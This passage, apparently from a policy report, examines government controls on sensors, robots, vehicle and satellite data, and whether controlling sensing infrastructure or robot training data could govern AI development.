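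A broad ban would probably hurt American AI developers before it hurt Chinese ones. A new lidar may scan in a different pattern or have a different range, so a developer that switched suppliers might have to adapt its old recordings or collect new ones. A five-year transition would give developers time to record with both the old and new sensors.

### Foreign drones and robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. It also keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider too risky, and new models of that equipment cannot get approval.

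On 22 December 2025, the FCC (2025) added foreign-made drones and their critical components, which include cameras and other sensors, to its Covered List. Pillsbury explains that the reasons included unauthorised surveillance and the theft of sensitive data. The ban exempts toy drones and drones that the government has approved individually. Until January 2028, it also exempts drones on a Pentagon list and those with enough American content. Operators can keep flying the drones they own, so the listing doesn't stop anyone from using an older drone to collect aerial images for training.

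The FCC added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List on 28 July 2026. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) warns that others could use the data these robots collect "to surveil Americans", and that an attacker could take control of the robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the incidents behind the decision. In early 2026, a security flaw let outsiders access the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots. An earlier flaw, reportedly in robots from the Chinese company Unitree, let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby.

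The listing covers machines that move along the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), and have a sensor, a network connection and controlling software. These include humanoids, four-legged robots and many robot vacuum cleaners. The listing excludes robots that stay in one place, so a university can still import new models of the fixed arms that researchers use to collect much of their teleoperated data.

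A robot counts as foreign unless its maker assembles it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Components from allied countries don't count toward it. A robot with $20,000 worth of components would need more than $13,000 of them to come from the United States now, and more than $15,000 in 2029.

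This is a poor test of whether a robot is secure, because a German robot with excellent encryption fails it and an American-made robot with a careless password system can pass. Older models, which include the robots most likely to have the known flaws, can also stay on the market, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The test better suits the other stated purpose, which is to reduce dependence on foreign factories.

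This rule also does little to control AI models. The definition of a robot's software includes model weights, or parameters, but Sidley points out that only the hardware's origin determines whether the listing applies. An American-made robot could run a model trained in China without breaking the rule.

The effect on robot training data is likely to be small at first, because most new recordings come from people wearing cameras or carrying grippers, and neither device is a mobile robot. But foreign robots already on sale may gradually fall behind. Their makers can send out certain software updates until at least January 2029, but they need further permission to change the hardware, for example to add better touch sensors to an approved model.

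A separate FCC proposal would affect researchers sooner. K&L Gates reports that it would cut the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty robots are enough for most university laboratories but too few for a large teleoperation hall.

In the longer run, the listing could affect who gets recordings from robots at work. About 15,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, and Unitree and AgiBot each supplied more than 5,000 of them, according to PBS's *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security*. Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. If every robot logged three useful hours on 250 days a year, 10,000 robots would produce 7.5 million hours and 300 would produce 225,000. Few humanoids work that much yet, but the Chinese companies could gain a lead of that size without any American customers.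 An analyst quoted by PBS expects the ban to shield American developers from price competition but not to slow China's humanoid development much.

In October 2026 the FCC also barred two unnamed products because they contained a chip from a Huawei subsidiary, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Such chips are common in dashcams and home security cameras, so the restriction could eventually raise the price of the cheap cameras that data collectors use. The same article reports an exemption for Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

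Congress is considering further limits on robots. The table shows which American measures were in force in early December 2026 and which were only proposals.

| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-vehicle rule | Chinese and Russian connection and self-driving technology in passenger cars | in force for software, from model year 2030 for hardware |
| Connected Vehicle Security Act | vehicles, software and hardware linked to China | bill, awaiting a House vote |
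| FCC drone listing | new models of foreign drones and critical components | in force |
| FCC robot listing | new models of foreign mobile robots | in force |
| Limit on research imports | more than 40 foreign robots per importer | proposed in July 2026 |
| SAFE LiDAR Act | lidar from foreign adversaries | bill |
| Securing Infrastructure from Adversaries Act | federal transport money for users of certain foreign lidar | bill |
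| American Security Robotics Act | federal purchase and use of Chinese ground robots | bill introduced in March 2026 |
| GUARD Act | imports of robots that officials find to be a security threat | bill introduced in June 2026 |

The Office of Senator Tom Cotton announced one of the last two bills in *Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans’ Data from Foreign Adversaries* (2026), and the Select Committee on the CCP announced the other in *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026). Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the House has also passed a defence bill that would stop the military from using Chinese humanoid robots.

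### Thermal cameras leaving the country

Export controls on sensors are much older than the current concern about AI. They exist mainly to keep military equipment, such as night-vision systems and missile guidance, away from hostile forces. The American list of controlled goods has a category for sensors and lasers, and much of it follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on arms and goods with both civilian and military uses.

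Many uncooled thermal cameras, which form pictures from heat, need an export licence for most destinations if they take more than nine pictures a second. Slower ones face much lighter controls. Nine pictures a second is enough to find a leaking pipe, but makes a fast target hard to follow.

The limit would also inconvenience developers of self-driving cars. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour moves about 3.1 metres between pictures if its camera takes nine a second, compared with 0.9 metres at 30 a second. A developer abroad who could buy only the slower camera would get far fewer pictures of a pedestrian stepping into the road at night.

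In practice, export controls on sensors are a minor obstacle to AI training. Robot developers mostly use ordinary cameras, which companies can export almost anywhere. Lidar controls mainly cover specialised equipment, such as lidar for spacecraft or for surveying the seabed, and generally don't cover the kind used in cars. Even if the United States tightened these controls, it could not withhold much from China, because Chinese companies dominate the lidar market.

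Chinese companies such as Guide Infrared and Raytron also make thermal cameras. American controls may have encouraged this industry by making it harder for its customers to buy abroad, though China would have had military reasons to build it anyway. Since September 2023, China has required export licences for some of the infrared cameras, radars and lasers that drones carry.

### American data leaving the country

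The US Justice Department restricts data instead of devices. Its rule on bulk sensitive data took effect on 8 April 2025, and auditing and reporting duties followed in October. The rule names six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. American companies may not sell or license large amounts of certain data to these countries or to companies and people linked to them. American companies must meet government security requirements before giving them access to such data through a supplier, employment or investment agreement.

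The limits depend on how many Americans, or how many devices in the United States, the data covers over 12 months.

| Type of data | The rule applies above | Example from a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people | readings from a DNA sequencer |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people | measurements of a blood sample |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | face, voice or gait records used for identification |
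| Precise location | 1,000 devices | position logs from cars or headsets |
| Health data | 10,000 people | heart rates and medical scans |
| Financial data | 10,000 people | – |
| Listed personal identifiers | 100,000 people | device numbers linked to names |

Suppose an American company sends 1,500 people home with headsets that record their housework and log their location to within a few metres. The rule would bar the company from selling the full recordings to a Chinese robot developer, because they contain precise locations for more than 1,000 devices. It would still apply if the company encrypted the recordings or anonymised them by removing names. But if the company deleted the locations, the remaining video of hands and dishes would probably fall outside the rule. Faces count as biometric identifiers only if someone has enrolled them in a system for recognising people, and the rule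 has no category for finger movements or grip force.

The rule also does not cover data that is lawfully available to everyone in open repositories, so a Chinese developer can download NVIDIA's 100,000 open hours of egocentric video. For manipulation data, whether a company chooses to publish matters more than this restriction.

The effect on medical AI could be much greater, because the rule specifically protects health records and genomes. The rule is also one of the few security rules whose stated reasons include AI. According to the 2024 presidential order behind it, hostile countries could use Americans' data to build and improve AI, which would help them exploit the data for spying or blackmail.

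The Justice Department also considered data that a trained model can reproduce. In one of the rule's examples, an American subsidiary of a company from a country of concern trains a chatbot on Americans' health data, which users can get the chatbot to reveal. If the subsidiary knows this and sells access to its parent company, it breaks the rule. A robot model that had learned to hold a cup from thousands of recordings would be very different, because it would output movements rather than anyone's medical history.

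### Chinese data leaving the country

China worries about foreign companies' cars for much the same reasons the United States worries about Chinese ones. In March 2021, news agencies reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that the company would be shut down if it used its cars to spy.

Later that year, China's internet regulator and four other government bodies issued rules on car data, which took effect on 1 October 2021. They require companies to keep "important data" in China unless it passes a government security assessment. This category includes:

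- video and images from outside the car that show faces or number plates
- location and traffic data from sensitive areas, such as military zones
- data on traffic volumes and goods transport that reflects how the economy is doing
- personal information about more than 100,000 people

The first of these covers much of what a self-driving system learns from, since almost any video of a city street shows a face or a number plate. Blurring both could take the video out of that category, but not the others. Carmakers may also struggle to tell which places are sensitive, because governments don't usually publish the locations of secret sites. In June 2025, China's industry ministry published draft guidelines to help carmakers work out which data they could send abroad.

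China wants cars to record more data, provided the authorities can supervise it. According to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026), a national standard will require new cars with driver-assistance systems to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. A company that sells cars in both China and the US may need Chinese connectivity technology in China but have to avoid it in the US.

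China's general rules on data exports also cover robot recordings. Since March 2024, most companies have needed a security assessment to export important data, personal information on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information on more than 10,000. The Wuhan training centre has only 40 trainers, too few to trigger an assessment on numbers alone. Its recordings would still need one if regulators classed them as important data, as they could with footage of a defence factory, for example.

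### Permission to measure Chinese roads

China's mapping law applies even earlier, when a car takes the measurement. Under the law, last revised in 2017, foreign organisations need government approval and a Chinese partner to survey or map the country. Many governments restrict some measurements from orbit by licensing satellites, but few treat an ordinary car as a surveying instrument.

China's natural resources ministry said in an August 2022 notice that a smart car is surveying when it records its coordinates together with images or laser measurements of the road around it. The company that controls the data must therefore have a surveying licence or hire a licensed company to handle it. Foreign-owned carmakers have to hire a licensed company, because China does not let foreign investors hold the licence for making navigation maps.

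The partner collects, stores and processes the restricted data. Companies must also use an official method to shift the coordinates on public maps, so that the maps do not reveal exact positions. The shift complicates navigation but has less effect on a model that steers mainly by camera. Losing direct access to the original recordings affects such a model more.

These restrictions give Chinese developers an advantage over foreign rivals in controlling their data. A Chinese carmaker can own a licensed mapping company, store the recordings in its own data centre and train on them there. A foreign carmaker has to share control of such data with a partner, which may also supply its competitors.

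### Tesla's driving software in China

Several of these restrictions have affected Tesla. In May 2021 it announced that a new data centre in China would store all the data from cars it sold on the mainland. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Tesla had also agreed a deal with the Chinese technology company Baidu that gave it access to Baidu's mapping licence.

The data centre solved the problem of storage but not of training. In January 2025, Musk told investors that China did not allow Tesla to send its training video out of the country, while the American government did not allow it to train in China. Musk did not name the American rule, but he was probably referring to the export controls on advanced AI chips, which made it difficult to build a large training centre in China.

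Musk said Tesla had instead used videos of Chinese streets from the internet to teach its software about local signs and traffic rules. It also built Chinese road features into a simulator. Bus lanes were especially difficult, because drivers may use some of them only at certain hours and are automatically fined, based on camera footage, for using them at other times.

The internet videos had no action labels, but Tesla already had an enormous number of labelled recordings from other countries. The software could learn to steer and brake from those recordings, and learn what a Chinese bus lane looks like from the videos.

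Tesla released its city-driving features in China in February 2025. Drivers soon posted videos of cars entering bus and bicycle lanes or running red lights, and some reported several fines. Five months later, the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested driver-assistance systems from dozens of models in dangerous situations. Two Teslas passed five of the six motorway tests, the best result of any brand. Musk wrote that Tesla had done this even though China's export laws left it with no local training data. He presumably meant recordings from Tesla's own cars in China, since the company had used Chinese videos from the internet.

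The two results are compatible. Dongchedi's motorway tests involved hazards such as a stopped vehicle or roadworks, which a car should avoid in much the same way everywhere, while bus lane hours depend on local rules. If this explanation is right, a developer can use data from abroad to teach a car general driving skills and needs local data mainly for signs, rules and habits. Six tests are too few to prove it, and drivers' videos tend to show the worst mistakes, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that robots can transfer skills from varied recordings to new places.

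The restrictions therefore delayed and worsened Tesla's Chinese product but did not block it. They probably had little effect on the software Tesla sells elsewhere, because the company could record as much as it wanted in other countries. A smaller foreign company without millions of cars outside China would have had far more trouble.

### National barriers and third countries

These rules affect driving data most because it is tied to a place. A company that wants to sell self-driving cars in a country eventually needs recordings from that country's roads. The Chinese and American governments restrict each other's cars and data, which makes it harder for any company to build one system for both markets. They also protect their own developers, whether or not they intended to.

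Manipulation data is easier to collect abroad. American companies already buy much of their footage from India, where neither the Justice Department's limits on Americans' data nor China's mapping law generally applies. A Chinese company could hire people there too. As long as robots learn nearly as much from recordings made in a Bengaluru kitchen as from those made in Boston or Beijing, a government that restricts only its own country's recordings will mostly change where developers collect data.

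## What does satellite imagery show about cutting off access?

The United States has licensed commercial imaging satellites since the 1990s, longer than any government has tried to control another large network of civilian sensors. Satellite pictures should also be easier to control than videos of people washing dishes, because only a few companies own the sharpest cameras and every picture passes through a company's servers before a customer sees it. In 2025 and 2026, the US government used that control against Ukraine and then over the Middle East.

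### The American licence

Under a 1992 law, anyone who operates a private imaging satellite from the United States needs a licence from the Commerce Department, as does any American citizen or company that operates one from abroad. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), also let officials limit imaging in a crisis, a power often called shutter control. If the defence secretary or the secretary of state decides that a limit is necessary, the commerce secretary can order companies to temporarily stop taking or sharing certain pictures. Companies must be able to obey such an order at any time.

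Since 2020, this power has depended on what other companies sell.

| Tier | Who else offers similar images? | Can officials order a limit in a crisis? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a supplier without a US licence, such as a foreign company | no |
| 2 | only other companies with US licences | yes |
| 3 | nobody | yes, and they can add temporary conditions, at first for up to a year |

Images count as similar if a customer could buy one instead of the other, given their detail, their wavelengths and how often the satellite passes over. If an American company launches a radar satellite that shows finer detail than anything on the market, the satellite starts in Tier 3. If a second American company matches it, the satellite can move to Tier 2. Once a Chinese company sells equally good images, the satellite belongs in Tier 1, and officials lose the power to order limits, which by then would cost American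 companies sales without hiding much.

In the same reform, the government also dropped special conditions on radar, short-wave infrared and night-time imaging, SpaceNews reported. Officials can no longer add conditions to a licence after issuing it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*.

### Pictures of Israel

A 1996 law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, applies in all three tiers. It bars American companies from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For about two decades, officials kept the limit at two metres per pixel, so a parked car took up about two pixels.

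Foreign companies began producing sharper pictures than that limit allowed. By the early 2010s, a French satellite was taking pictures with half-metre pixels, and archaeologists at Oxford University later pointed out that anyone could buy such pictures of Israel. In 2020, the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, at which the same car covers about 50 pixels.

The amendment could keep detailed pictures off the market only while no one but American companies could take them. For several years after that, it mainly restricted American sellers and the researchers who relied on them. The Commerce Department could not relax the limit until it noticed that the market had changed, and the tier system has the same weakness.

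### Ukraine's six days

Ukraine got many of its satellite images from the American company Maxar through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery, a portal run by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The US government had bought the images and let Ukrainian users see them. Ukrainian forces lost access on 6 March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and military aid, according to Seyler (2025) of ABC News. The agency said it was following the administration's directive on support to Ukraine.

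The US government did not need its licensing powers to suspend Ukraine's access, because it was closing accounts that it paid for. Maxar said in a statement carried by Arab News that its other customer programmes had not changed. Industry sources told Breaking Defense that they could still photograph Ukraine (*NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery*, 2025). Ukraine could therefore have tried to buy images directly, but it would have needed money and time to negotiate a contract.

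Ukrainians had relied on Maxar to track Russian troops and assess damage in occupied territory and inside Russia, according to Militarnyi's *Maxar Cuts Off Ukraine’s Access To Satellite Imagery*. They also had other sources. A Ukrainian charity had bought the use of a radar satellite from the Finnish company ICEYE in 2022, and France said it was still sharing intelligence. Users began to regain access to Maxar's imagery on 12 March, a day after talks between the American and Ukrainian governments, Euromaidan Press reported in *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (2025). The cutoff lasted six days, which was too short to show whether Ukraine could have managed without American imagery.

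### The Middle East in 2026

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying its pictures of the Gulf states by 96 hours. The delay did not cover Iran, according to an AFP report in Energy Daily. Planet and its rival Vantor, formerly Maxar, both restricted access that month and said no government had ordered them to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

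On 4 April, Planet told customers it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. This time Planet cited a request from the US government. It wrote in the email, quoted in The Free Press Journal, that Washington had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". Vantor said the government had not contacted it directly and that it was applying its own access controls, according to New Space Economy (2026).

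KeepTrack (2026) reports that Planet withheld pictures taken from 9 March onward. The company had restored the imagery by 5 July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), so the earliest withheld pictures were unavailable for almost four months.

News organisations lost one of their few ways to verify strikes and assess damage in places reporters could not safely reach, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026). European companies supplied some of the missing images but could not deliver them as quickly as the larger American operators, ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* (2026) reports.

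The *Washington Post* found another substitute, which Kelevitch (2026) describes in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Its reporters collected 128 satellite pictures of American bases that Iranian state-affiliated media had published, and checked 109 of them against free pictures from Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission. Sentinel-2's sharpest pictures have pixels ten metres wide, which is too coarse to show much of a damaged building but enough to show that something large has burned or collapsed. The reporters documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 military sites.

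Iranian media therefore still had detailed pictures of American bases, even though Washington wanted to keep such pictures from Iran. The hold may not have failed, though, because a picture several days old can show whether a missile hit a hangar but not which aircraft are parked there now. Outsiders can't tell whether the hold prevented any attacks, because nobody has published evidence of how Iran chose its targets.

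In the autumn, the US government again asked companies to limit pictures of the Middle East because Iran might use them to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026), an account of *New York Times* reporting, attributes the restrictions to a different motive, hiding the effects of US strikes. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reports that Planet's new limits also affect Gaza and southern Lebanon, where people use the pictures to assess harm to civilians.

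These limits were still in place in early December. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that the House Intelligence Committee has also asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. The committee would have less reason to want a plan if companies always complied with requests.

### Free public images

Two public programmes give away pictures of most of the Earth's land. The United States has run Landsat since 1972 and made its archive free in 2008. The European Union's Copernicus programme includes Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-1, whose radar works at night and through cloud. Both programmes' pictures are much coarser than those from the best commercial satellites, and days can pass between pictures of the same place. The pictures are good enough to map crops or floods, and they have long been a fallback when a company refuses to sell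 its own.

The fallback became less dependable in 2026. According to the Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the United States asked the EU on 26 May to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The Council agreed on 13 July, using an existing power to protect the security of EU space systems. The stated reason was that other states or armed groups might use the data against the EU or its allies.

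The published decision gave the coordinates of the corners of the restricted zone, which covers about 100,000 square kilometres of open sea. Two weeks later, the Council of the European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the publication void. It gave no reason, but officials may have regretted printing the coordinates.

Copernicus can often release data well before the EU's 24-hour delay ends. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* (2026) reports that Sentinel-1 data was available in under three hours on average during most of 2023. The article also criticises the EU for setting no end date or review date. The European Commission said only that the delay would last as long as necessary.

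The EU has also restricted satellite images of other places. Hunterbrook Media's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* describes an earlier case in which users found sudden gaps in Sentinel-2 coverage. In November 2026, the EU confirmed that it was restricting its images of the Middle East, and Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports that an investigation had documented a 24-hour delay in images of Gaza and the West Bank. Governments can withhold data from the public programmes they run, even when that data is normally free.

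### New pictures and old archives

Delaying the release of satellite images by a day can be very effective at hiding where ships are. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in 24 hours, which is more than the roughly 450-kilometre width of the EU's restricted zone. The delay matters less for an airfield, which stays in the same place, although the aircraft on it may have moved.

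| Use of the pictures | 24-hour delay | American pictures withheld for four months |
|---|---|---|
| finding a moving ship | nearly useless | possible with another fast supplier |
| checking damage to a building | possible a day later | possible with foreign or coarser pictures |
| estimating a harvest | hardly affected | free public pictures are usually enough |
| training a model to recognise buildings | hardly affected | possible with older pictures or other places |

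The last row matters most for AI. A developer who wants a model to recognise runways can train it on ten-year-old pictures from anywhere. They would need recent pictures only to teach it about something new, such as a type of launcher that did not exist before the war. But someone using the model to monitor a particular runway needs a new picture for each check.

Withdrawing an archive is much harder than withholding new pictures. When Planet applied its hold to pictures taken since 9 March, it could remove them from its own service, but not from the computers of customers who had already downloaded them. A contract might require those customers to delete their copies, but someone would have to check that they had done so.

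A trained model is even harder to take back. In 2023, NASA and IBM released Prithvi, a model trained on Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, for anyone to download. If both satellite programmes closed, people could still use their copies of Prithvi to map a flood if they could get an image of it from another source. A government that cuts off satellite data can therefore make an AI system less useful within hours, but the cutoff does almost nothing to undo the system's training.

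### When cutting off access worked

Washington could cut off Ukraine's access to satellite imagery overnight because it controlled the accounts and the users had no equivalent contract ready. In the Middle East, Washington relied more on its position as a customer. NEWSru.co.il notes that the US government is the satellite companies' main client, which gives the companies a strong reason to grant its requests even when the law doesn't require it. In 2001, a US agency had used its buying power to get exclusive rights to one company's pictures of Afghanistan, paying about $1.9 million for the first month.

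Under the 2020 tier system, officials lose the power to order a limit once a foreign company sells similar pictures, on the theory that a limit would then achieve little. But a limit can still be effective if the foreign pictures arrive late, because a two-day delay makes them a poor substitute for someone tracking a ship. Foreign suppliers may also cooperate, as the EU did when the United States asked it to delay Copernicus data.

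China has little reason to cooperate with restrictions on satellite pictures. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, told the *New York Times* that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il. American officials had already accused a Chinese company of providing pictures that helped the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, target American warships. Restricting American and European pictures can therefore hamper journalists and aid workers more than an armed group with a Chinese supplier.

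Each restriction also encourages customers to find a supplier that Washington can't influence. In August 2026, Saudi Arabia signed a defence agreement with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have imaging satellites. The United Arab Emirates already controls five radar satellites that can show details as small as 25 centimetres. Kelevitch doubts that any of this makes these countries independent, because the Emirates built their satellites with the Finnish company ICEYE and Pakistan launches its own from China. Another American request would affect them less, but Finland or China could still make it difficult for them to replace their satellites.

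## Could control of sensing infrastructure govern AI development?

The US government could hold back satellite pictures because only a few companies sold the sharpest ones. Some researchers hope governments can steer AI development in a similar way, by controlling what developers need instead of regulating the systems they build. Most proposals for this approach, called input governance, concern compute. But robot developers also need sensing infrastructure (the devices, networks and organisations that produce sensor data at scale), so governments might try to control that too.

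### Four properties of a controllable input

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make compute attractive as a target for governance. Large-scale computing is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 advanced chips draws more than 25 megawatts of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, because one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only ASML produces.

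Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, but rate data medium for excludability and quantifiability and low for detectability and concentration. Their rating for data covers all kinds, though, and a satellite is much harder to hide than a text file. The table applies their test to six parts of sensing infrastructure.

| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply-chain concentration |
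|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor components | Low: small parts that also go into phones | Medium: export licences can block specialised sensors but not ordinary cameras | Medium: factories can count parts, but not what people record with them | Medium: a few companies dominate lidar and image sensors, but many make other types |
| Satellites | High: anyone can track their orbits | Medium: companies can refuse customers, but foreign suppliers and old copies remain | High: outsiders know how many there are and how much detail they capture | Medium: few companies, but in several countries |
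| Vehicle fleets | High: owners register cars and drive them in public | Medium: a country can bar foreign fleets only from its own roads | Medium: the number of cars is public, but not how much footage companies keep | Medium: a few dozen large carmakers |
| Robots and drones | Medium: teleoperation halls are conspicuous, but single machines are not | Medium: import bans block new models but leave existing machines in use | Medium: shipments are easy to count, but useful hours are not | Medium: two companies shipped most humanoids in 2025, but many make robot arms |
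| Wearable cameras | Low: an ordinary phone will do | Low: shops everywhere sell suitable cameras | Low: the usable share of footage varies from under 30% to about 80% | Low: many companies sell recording kits |
| Stored datasets | Low: they fit on hard drives | Medium: owners can keep them private but cannot recall published copies | Medium: hours are easy to count, but quality is not | Low: many companies and universities hold them |

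The ratings for stored datasets are the ones Sastry and colleagues give to data in general. The others are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

Of the main kinds of sensing equipment, satellites are the most like compute in how easily governments can control them, and wearable cameras are the least. Governments therefore have the least control over the equipment that matters most for robots, because developers now get most of their data on handling objects from people who wear or carry recording devices.

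A concentrated supply chain is also less useful for controlling AI if the product has many other buyers. Governments could pressure the few companies that make most of the world's image sensors, but the same sensors go into phones, so it would be hard to cut off robot developers without cutting off phone makers too.

### Could an inspector find a million hours of video?

If several governments agreed to require a licence for recording a million hours of egocentric video, inspectors would have to detect violations.

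A worker who delivers six usable hours a day for 250 days a year produces 1,500 hours. At that rate, 100,000 hours take about 67 worker-years, and a million hours take about 667. If each kit costs 3,000 to 8,000 yuan, equipping 667 people costs between 2 million and 5.3 million yuan, or roughly $300,000 to $800,000.

An order for 667 devices would hardly stand out. According to 智东西's *五一视界加码具身智能，发布AperData数采产品矩阵、软件平台AperOS* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the company 51World can make 7,000 recording devices a week and still cannot meet demand. The order would take less than a tenth of its weekly capacity. Buyers also have other suppliers. The depth-camera company Orbbec sells head-mounted, handheld and wrist devices and will manufacture them for other firms, according to Gasgoo's *Orbbec Launches Hardware Platform for Body-less Data Collection* (2026). 雷峰网's *WRC 2026：具身数采凶猛，千军万马集体入场*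 (2026) reports that by August both large technology companies and component makers were entering the business.

Making the equipment more expensive would not help much either. 51World estimates that hardware accounts for only about 15% of the cost of running its devices for a year, and most of the rest goes on locations, labour and computing. If a licensing scheme doubled the price of the devices, the total cost would rise by about 15%.

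Six usable hours a day is optimistic. Full-time collectors in large Chinese cities have to deliver only three, and customers can use less than 30% of crowdsourced footage.

| Assumption | Usable hours per worker per year | Worker-years for 100,000 hours | Worker-years for 1 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six usable hours a day | 1,500 | 67 | 667 |
| Three usable hours a day | 750 | 133 | 1,333 |
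| Six hours filmed a day, 30% usable | 450 | 222 | 2,222 |

Even 2,222 people could work in one large garment factory, and spreading the recording over three years would reduce the workforce to about 740. Some developers need much less footage. The 20,000 hours behind *EgoScale* would take 13 worker-years at six usable hours a day, so the staff of a small office could record them.

Larger collections need more people, but each person may record very little. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site 虎嗅, describes a plan by the retailer JD.com to gather 10 million hours of data in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people, which would average about 17 hours each. 虎嗅 also reports that a data company spun out of the robot maker AgiBot had made 20,000 wearable kits by the end of August 2026 and recorded over a million hours, or only about 50 hours per kit. If all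 those kits recorded six usable hours a day, they would produce 30 million hours a year.

According to 易, collectors can rent a kit for 19 to 39 yuan ($3 to $6) a day instead of buying one. Others use their own phones. 钛媒体's *谁在赚机器人的「学费」？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, describes a woman in her fifties in Shandong who films herself cooking and cleaning for six hours a day and earns 120 yuan. Inspectors would struggle to detect this work because it looks like ordinary housework.

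The finished collection is also easy to hide. At one megabit per second, which gives fairly low quality, a million hours of video take up 450 terabytes and would fit on about twenty large hard drives.

Teleoperation would be much easier to detect. In *The Robotics Data Gap*, the robot-data entrepreneur An (2026) puts the cost of one recording rig at $50,000 to $150,000. If each rig delivered three usable hours a day for 250 days a year, recording a million hours in a year would take 1,333 rigs, costing $67 million to $200 million. The Wuhan training centre has about 75 square metres for each trainer. At that density, the rigs would need 100,000 square metres, or about 14 football pitches. An inspector could look for the building, the equipment orders and the electricity use. A limit on robot data might therefore be enforceable if robots had to learn mainly from teleoperation. However, Generalist's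 GEN-1 suggests that they don't have to, at least for simple tasks.

Inspectors would probably learn the most about wearable cameras from the people wearing them. The tailors near Delhi talked to journalists, and a programme with hundreds of such workers would be hard to keep secret. But the tailors did not know who would use the footage or how many other factories were recording, so informants could show that someone was collecting data but not whether the total had passed a legal limit.

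### The case for controlling data anyway

Controls on compute can miss small, specialised models, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a serious gap and compares two models that mark the part of a photograph matching a written description. The smaller model, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 out of 100, while the larger, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. The score measures how closely the marked area overlaps the correct one. This kind of software can help to assess damaged buildings or select military targets.

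The comparison shows that a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because the two models also differ in design. Gupta and colleagues want regulators to consider the size and content of datasets and to test what models can do with them. They also warn against overregulating in reaction to each new fear.

A regulator who watched only for very large training runs would miss some robot models. In the RoboJEPA experiments, models learned to push an object towards a target after about 10²² arithmetic operations of training. The European Union's threshold for extra scrutiny of general-purpose models is 10²⁵, a thousand times higher, and several American proposals use 10²⁶.

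*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) proposes controls at several points between the person who produces data and the developer who trains on it. Suppose a worker with a head camera records a dangerous process in a chemical plant. The plant could hide a unique identifier, called a canary token, in the recording and register the token with a regulator. Developers would have to scan their training data for registered tokens and remove anything that contained one. A company that sold the footage would have to check who was buying it and tell the government, much as banks verify their customers. The developer would have to filter out harmful material, protect its datasets from theft and, above a certain threshold, disclose them to an auditor.

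Some of these measures would work better than others for sensor data. A canary token is useless if the developer does not look for it, and software that reduces a video to the positions of 21 points on a hand would probably erase it. Customer checks do not affect a developer that hires its own people to wear cameras. Disclosure is more promising, because the companies with the largest collections already announce how many hours they have. An auditor could make those figures comparable by asking how much of the footage is usable, where people recorded it and whether it includes force or action labels.

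Hausenloy and colleagues also expect the shortage of good data to create natural points where governments could slow the growth of AI. This is more plausible for robots than for AI as a whole, because AI progress sped up in 2026 without depending on new sensor data.

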